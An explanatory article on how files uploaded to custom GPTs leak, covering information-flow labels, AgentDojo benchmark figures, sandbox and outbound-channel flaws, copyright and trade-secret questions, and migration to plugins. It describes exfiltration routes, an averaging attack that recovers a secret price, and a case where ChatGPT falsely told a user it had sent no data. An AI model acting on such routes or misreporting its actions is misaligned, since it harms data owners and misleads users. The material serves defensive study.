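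Code makes this harder to enforce. FIDES doesn't track what happens inside a tool, so it gives the tool's result the combined labels of everything the tool may have read. If a program opens the whole workbook, everything it writes gets the strictest label in the workbook, even if it used only the advertised prices. The platform would therefore have to split the workbook and give each program only the columns its task required.

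It would also have to check labels in a different place. Costa and colleagues assume that the user is honest and that the danger comes from instructions hidden in emails or web pages. FIDES checks labels before the assistant uses a tool, such as one that sends an email, but does not check replies to the user. In the shop, the leak occurs in the replies and download links. The researchers note that the same design can check replies too.

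CaMeL, a related system, records where each value came from and who may receive it. It calls these records capabilities, although they work more like labels than like the tokens Hardy proposed. Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that CaMeL's rules for individual tools can be more precise than a single rule for all data, but that its security depends on somebody writing each rule correctly.

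### What labels cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues measured how label checks affect task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. They compared FIDES with a basic assistant, both running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic assistant. With the checks on, no attack truly succeeded against either system. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there were no attacks.

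| Setting | Basic assistant, no checks | Basic assistant, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84% | 42% | 50% |

Adding checks to the basic assistant halved the number of tasks it completed. FIDES recovered some of them by keeping labelled data out of the main model's context. The model receives only a placeholder, such as a name for "the text of the third email", and can pass it to another tool without reading the text, so the label stays on that text instead of spreading to the whole conversation. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the gap between FIDES and the basic assistant with checks grew from about 8 points to 16 in favour of FIDES.

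Girrens and Wang tested a stricter design, in which the model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. Software checks the labels along the whole plan and either runs it exactly as written or rejects it. On AgentDojo, the label checks cut completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0% and successful attacks to zero. On a version where later requests depended on earlier ones, completed tasks fell from 62.5% to 35.3%.

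These figures probably overstate what the shop would lose. Most of the loss came from labels that mark data as untrustworthy, which stop a document written by a stranger from steering the assistant's actions. Many legitimate banking tasks require the assistant to act on such documents, such as a file with payment instructions. The shop needs secrecy labels, which restrict who may read the data. Neither study measures how much an assistant that answers the public from its builder's files would lose with secrecy labels alone.

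Both systems are research prototypes, though Microsoft has published the code for FIDES. Adopting either one would also make a platform's assistant slower. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, reports that existing methods slow assistants down substantially, especially when they have to run the model several times to find out which inputs affected an answer.

### Deciding that a bar chart is harmless

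Suppose a customer asks for a bar chart of the average advertised price of grinders, espresso machines and filter brewers. If the whole workbook has one label, the chart inherits that label and the platform blocks the chart, even though the prices are public. Labeling each column separately solves this problem.

They don't help with a chart of the average lowest acceptable price, which depends on a confidential column. The chart might still be harmless. If the shop sells 40 grinders, a reader can't learn much about any one of them from their average. But if it sells only one filter brewer, the average for brewers is that machine's lowest acceptable price.

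Two charts of averages can also reveal a secret price that neither shows alone. Suppose one chart gives the average lowest price of all 40 grinders as £1,200, and another gives the average without one particular grinder as £1,195. The totals are 40 × £1,200 = £48,000 and 39 × £1,195 = £46,605, so the missing grinder's lowest price is £1,395.

Lifting a label from a result is called declassification. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, cites earlier work that sorts the rules for this by what they release, who may release it, where and when. The shop's owner could use the same headings:

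- The chart may show averages for fixed categories of at least 20 machines, rounded to the nearest £50.
- The owner sets this rule in advance, and neither the model nor the customer can change it.
- The chart leaves as a picture, since a chart inside a spreadsheet usually carries the figures behind it.
- The figures change once a quarter, so a customer can't compare the chart before and after the shop adds a machine.

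Fixed categories would prevent the customer from asking for grinders with one left out. Rounding would help even if that failed, because each average could be off by £25. The subtraction could then be off by up to 40 × £25 + 39 × £25 = £1,975, which is more than the grinder's price.

FIDES supports a simpler kind of limited release. Its labels can record that a result is only a yes or no, or one choice from a fixed list, and a rule can let such results through because they carry little information. For the shop, the result might be whether an offer meets the lowest acceptable price. A customer could still learn more by making repeated offers, just as when the shop's own server accepts or rejects them, so the platform would also have to count the answers each customer received.

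A model could help decide what to release, but its role should be limited. *Agent libOS* lets classifiers that judge meaning block a release or refer it to somebody else, but never approve one. In the shop, the owner's rule would still apply if such a model missed a problem, whereas a model that could approve releases could hand over the list by mistake.

The platform needs some mechanism for release because labels accumulate. If a customer asks for a quote and then for the opening hours, the second answer inherits the label on the prices already in the conversation. Researchers call this label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated it in teams of agents that shared tasks of up to 20 steps, and measured the share of steps that either introduced sensitive data or ran after an agent had already received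 some.

Labels spread less when more agents shared the work, and less still when only a few agents handled the sensitive steps. More agents also meant more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, a team of five has 10 connections and a team of 20 has 190. Even an ideal arrangement did not prevent the loss, so the researchers concluded that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. Their simulation used no language model or real workload, so it shows how labels spread under fixed rules but doesn't predict how much a particular product would lose.

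The shop should prepare each quote in a fresh sandbox and a separate model call, and return only the finished document to the main conversation. The price list's label would then stay with the quote, and the chatbot would answer the question about opening hours normally.

### Separate sandboxes

All of these controls depend on each assistant having its own sandbox, which ChatGPT did not provide until OpenAI fixed the problem in May 2024. Rehberger found that ordinary ChatGPT conversations shared a sandbox with the user's GPTs, and that one GPT could read and overwrite another's files.

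A check that covered only the shop's own files and download links could have missed a copy that left through another GPT. A label would have had to stay with the price list when the other GPT opened it. Rehberger recommended giving every GPT session its own sandbox. Google's Bard, since renamed Gemini, did not appear to share files between chats.

While the fault remained open, Rehberger noticed that OpenAI had turned Code Interpreter off by default in new GPTs, so builders who only wanted retrieval no longer exposed their files by accident.

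Sandboxes that look separate may still share an internal service. In September 2026, the security company Check Point published *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, a report by its research arm on a hidden channel between ChatGPT accounts. Sandboxes belonging to different accounts could not contact each other directly, but they could reach the same internal service, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. Check Point's researchers stored data there from one account and read it from another. The channel had already closed when they finished their report, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*, and OpenAI confirmed that it had retired the service.

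### Why a network ban leaves the download link open

Programs in the sandbox can't make requests to the internet, but customers can still download files that those programs save, because the platform collects each file and delivers it to the customer's browser. OpenAI designed downloads to work this way, so a stricter network ban would not affect them.

The other 2026 report from Check Point Research, *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel*, describes a sandbox that refused direct internet requests but could still leak data through a background service it used in normal operation. The researchers built a GPT that acted as a doctor and gave it a patient's lab results. The patient's name and the GPT's assessment reached the researchers' server, and the user saw no warning. When the user asked, ChatGPT replied that it had not sent the data anywhere.

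OpenAI told the researchers that it had already found the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, before the report came out on 30 March. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* notes that nobody knows whether attackers had used the flaw. OpenAI was able to close this route without taking a feature away from honest users, but closing the download link would affect every builder whose assistant produces documents.

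When a custom GPT uses an action to send data to an outside service, ChatGPT shows the user the destination and the data and asks for approval. This protects a café owner who has uploaded her accounts to the chat, because she can refuse. It would not protect a price list that a shop owner has uploaded to a custom GPT as a knowledge file, because the customer taking the list would be the one giving approval. The shop owner isn't in the conversation, so she has to decide beforehand, through a rule attached to the file.

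A check on outgoing files covers only the routes where the platform applies it, so knowledge files can still leak through hidden routes. Even if OpenAI had inspected every download in January 2026, before it fixed the flaw, a program could have sent the price list out through the background service without inspection.

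## Whether an uploaded file was ever secret: warnings, copyright and shared plugins

Whether a copy of the price list counts as a leak depends partly on what the shop's owner could expect when she uploaded it. Builders expect different things. The builder with the Word template only needs the assistant to use the file, and wants users to have it. The builder who started *Is it expected that users can open Knowledge Base JSON files* wants users to get answers but not to see or download the files. The shop's owner also needs the assistant to keep the supplier's cost column out of its answers, because a customer learning that cost would harm her even without a download.

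An assistant that uses data in its answers can't keep that data completely secret. If the supplier's cost affects no answer, the owner can delete the column. If it does affect answers, customers learn something about it, though perhaps not much. For example, an assistant that turns down £1,600 for a machine reveals only that the lowest acceptable price is higher.

A platform can let users get answers from a file without letting them download it, provided it blocks copies as well as originals. This protects a short file less, because users can rebuild more of it from the answers. A customer who asks about each of the shop's 400 machines ends up with the whole column of advertised prices, which would take little more than a day at 40 prompts every three hours. Rebuilding a 180-page handbook this way would take far longer and leave more gaps, so a builder with a long file has more reason to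 care whether users can download it.

### Publication or permission to use

Some people hold that a builder who gives a file to a public assistant has in effect published it, because retrieval is meant to pass file contents to whoever asks. OpenAI warned builders about downloads in 2023, and those who disliked the risk could turn off Code Interpreter or not upload the file. The forum user who answered the question about JSON files takes this view but does not appear to speak for OpenAI.

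The opposing view is that builders agreed only to let the assistant use their files, not to let it hand them out. A shop that tells a salesman its lowest price hasn't published that price, even though the salesman talks to strangers. After OpenAI began refusing to give users the original files, a builder could reasonably conclude that the 2023 warning no longer applied.

Shen and colleagues cite the refusal instructions in six GPTs as a sign that builders want protection. They found these instructions by investigating failed downloads, so they do not report how many of the 284 GPTs that leaked did so despite similar instructions. Wei and Xue's larger study of GPT instructions found that about 22% of builders had told their assistants to keep the instructions confidential. If builders treat files the same way, a sizeable minority want secrecy and the rest either don't mind or haven't thought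 about it.

A refusal instruction is also mixed evidence for the builders' side. It shows that the builder wanted to keep the file private, but the builder had probably realised that the assistant might give it away.

The argument that uploading a file amounts to publishing it is more convincing for the file's contents than for the file itself. Anyone who uploads a price list so that an assistant can answer questions from it should expect customers to learn the prices. But once the platform itself refused to deliver the original file, the owner could reasonably expect it to stay private. Both arguments change when the owner shares a GPT only with invited colleagues, since she has chosen who may read its answers.

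### What OpenAI promises builders

OpenAI's current help pages neither repeat the 2023 warning nor promise confidentiality. In its advice on creating GPTs, OpenAI tells builders who want the assistant to quote or cite a file to ask for this in the instructions. In 2024, the platform sent the text of retrieved files to users' browsers whatever the instructions said, so builders could not keep the text private by leaving out that request.

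The sharing page gives a similar impression. OpenAI lists what the public may see of a published GPT: its name, icon, description, category, capabilities, conversation starters and ratings, and details about the builder. The list doesn't mention knowledge files, but it may be incomplete, and it describes only what people see on the page. The 2024 study also found file IDs and types in the data behind each store listing.

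The privacy section of OpenAI's overview of GPTs covers only users' data. It explains whether the company trains models on conversations, whether builders can read them, and what happens to data that a GPT sends to outside services. A shop that uploads its price list to a GPT therefore gets no assurance in that section that customers can't read the file, although customers are assured that the shop can't read their chats.

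OpenAI protects some data much more strictly than knowledge files. Its *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) explains how the platform handles access tokens, the credentials that let ChatGPT use a person's account with another service. The platform encrypts the tokens, restricts and logs access to the decryption keys, and never puts the tokens in the model's input, so prompt injection has little chance of extracting them. A knowledge file can't be kept out of the input, because the assistant uses it by giving its text to the model.

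### Files that belonged to someone else

Many builders had uploaded material that was never theirs to keep secret. Two of the researchers on the 2024 download test read 566 of the PDFs they had obtained and sorted them by copyright status:

| Label | What the researchers looked for | PDFs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infringing | An explicit notice forbidding copying | 163 | 28.8% |
| Legitimate, or possibly so | For example, lecture slides, research papers and files under an open Creative Commons licence | 365 | 64.5% |
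| Unknown | A copyright symbol without an explicit notice | 38 | 6.7% |

The two readers labeled the files separately and agreed on 94.7% of them. They settled the other 30 by discussion. If each had used the labels in the final proportions, they would have agreed on about half the files by chance. Corrected for that, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) is about 0.89, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. They applied their rule consistently, but that doesn't make it a good test of infringement.

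A notice forbidding copying shows that somebody claims the copyright, but not who uploaded the file. A training company that put its own course in its own GPT would be labelled "infringing". Shen and colleagues counted research papers as legitimate or possibly legitimate, though a paper can belong to a publisher that never agreed to its reuse. They call their count an approximate lower bound, but it could be too high or too low.

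Their summary gives 28.8% as the share of leaked files that are copyrighted, but that figure covers only the PDFs, which were slightly less than half of the 1,177 files obtained. If none of the other 611 files infringed copyright, the share would be about 14%. The researchers chose PDFs because these often hold complete documents with clear copyright statements, so the other files may well have a lower rate. They also don't report how many GPTs the 163 copyrighted PDFs came from, so a few builders could account for many of them.

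The infringing files included books published by Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly, and training materials for certification exams that cost more than $2,000. A published textbook isn't secret, since anyone can buy it, and a free copy harms its publisher and author more than the builder who uploaded it. The training materials are different because their value depends on people paying for access.

The researchers also describe "internal annual information forms" from a listed company worth about $400 million, but these may not have been secret. Canadian listed companies file documents of that name publicly, so if these were the filed versions, they were no more secret than the textbooks.

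The count therefore doesn't show how many of the files were confidential. A working price list with no copyright notice might have been counted as legitimate, though its owner would mind a leak far more than a builder who had uploaded a scanned textbook.

### OpenAI's duty under copyright law

Shen and colleagues argue that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law of 1998, legally obliges OpenAI to remove infringing files promptly, and that its efforts so far are inadequate. The law works less directly than that. Section 512 of the US copyright code, which the DMCA added, shields a service from paying damages over material that it stores for its users, if the service meets certain conditions. The main ones are:

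- It does not know of the infringement, or of facts that make it obvious, or it removes the material quickly once it does.
- It does not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.
- It quickly removes or blocks material after receiving a proper notice from the copyright owner.

A service that ignores a takedown notice loses Section 512's protection, but the copyright owner must still show that the service is liable under ordinary copyright law. A service does not have to monitor its users or search for infringement to keep that protection. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to act on notices, but the DMCA gives it no general duty to search knowledge files for textbooks.

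Notices also work poorly for hidden files, because the copyright owner must identify the material well enough for the service to find it. A publisher can read a GPT's description in the store, but would have to question the GPT or inspect the background messages to learn that it held a particular book. Giving files random names, as the researchers advise builders to do, would make a pirated textbook harder for its publisher to find.

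This part of section 512, which predates chatbots that can run code, covers infringement that results from storing material at a user's direction. A builder directs OpenAI to store a textbook, but a program written by OpenAI's model produces the copy that a customer downloads. A court would have to decide whether the law's protection also covers that copy.

None of this would help the shop's owner much. She doesn't need a notice to remove her own price list from the assistant, and OpenAI can't remove a copy from a competitor's computer. Copyright also doesn't protect individual facts such as prices.

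Trade-secret law fits her problem better. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers information that is valuable because others don't know it, as long as its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The supplier's cost clearly has that kind of value, but whether her measures were reasonable is open to argument. She could point to her refusal instruction and the platform's block on original files, while a competitor could point to the 2023 warning and the public link she handed out. Her case would be much stronger if she had deleted the confidential columns or kept them on a server that returns only answers, and she would also be much less likely to need to sue.

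She would also have to show that the competitor acquired the secret by improper means. Under the Act, these include theft, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not lawful means such as reverse engineering. A competitor who got a price list simply by asking a public chatbot has a better defence than one who pretended to be the shop's owner.

### The move to plugins

Builders have to decide again where to keep their files, because OpenAI is due to retire custom GPTs on every ChatGPT plan on 11 December 2026 or, for the exceptions, 11 February 2027. The rules for creating GPTs and moving them to plugins vary by account, so OpenAI tells owners to follow the notice in their own account. People on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans can still use existing GPTs, and edit them if their subscription allows it.

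An owner may be able to move her GPT's instructions and knowledge files into a plugin. OpenAI transfers the latest published version and leaves out drafts and unpublished edits. Suppose the shop's owner replaces her price list with one without the confidential columns, but migrates before selecting "Update". The plugin would receive the old list, and she could no longer correct the copy in the custom GPT.

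OpenAI doesn't specify where a migrated file goes inside a plugin. Its developer documentation leaves two possibilities, a skill or an MCP server. Migration is unlikely to build a server for the owner, so her price list would probably become a reference file in a skill.

### Who can open a plugin's files

A custom GPT stays on OpenAI's servers, and users only chat with it. Users install plugins, which the whitepaper describes as "portable artifacts", before using them. Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, stores installed plugins in a local cache. If Codex is running on the user's own computer, the reference files are presumably there too, and the user can open them like any other file, without a download link or copying.

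The position is less clear for ChatGPT itself. OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* says workspace administrators can download any skill from their management page. Access to a shared plugin does not include permission to change it, but OpenAI does not specify whether an ordinary colleague who receives a skill can open or download its files. When an administrator deletes a skill, people with access can no longer use it, but OpenAI does not explain what happens to installed copies.

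People need to be able to inspect a plugin because it can start MCP servers, send data to outside services and include hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set moments, such as before the assistant uses a tool. OpenAI therefore encourages organisations to examine a plugin's skills, hooks and servers before distributing it. ChatGPT also scans uploaded skills and blocks those that look risky. These checks protect the person installing the plugin from its creator. The shop's owner wants to protect her plugin's contents from the people who install it, which is hard when they need to be able to check those contents.

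Sharing settings can still limit who gets the package. In a managed workspace, a new plugin starts private, and its creator can share it with named people, with anyone in the workspace who has the link, or through the workspace's directory. The shop's owner could use these settings to give her full price list to her staff. Her customers are outside her workspace, so a plugin for them would have to go in the public directory. She should assume that anyone who installs it can read its files.

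Developers can also submit a plugin they built for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to OpenAI as an archive. OpenAI tells them to keep each skill together with its scripts, references and assets, so anyone who has the archive also has the reference files, whichever assistant they use.

For staff, the owner could keep the price list in a service such as Google Drive or SharePoint and connect ChatGPT to it through an app. The app uses each employee's own permissions, not the owner's, so an employee who can't open the list in Drive can't get it through the assistant either. This avoids the confused-deputy problem. When an app uses a file for an answer, the platform processes the passages it needs and does not attach the whole file to the conversation. This setup would not help customers, who don't have permission to open the list and so would get no quotes from it.

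Some apps keep a searchable copy of the connected files and update it and the permissions every hour, so an employee using one who loses access to the list in Drive might still get answers from the list for up to about an hour.
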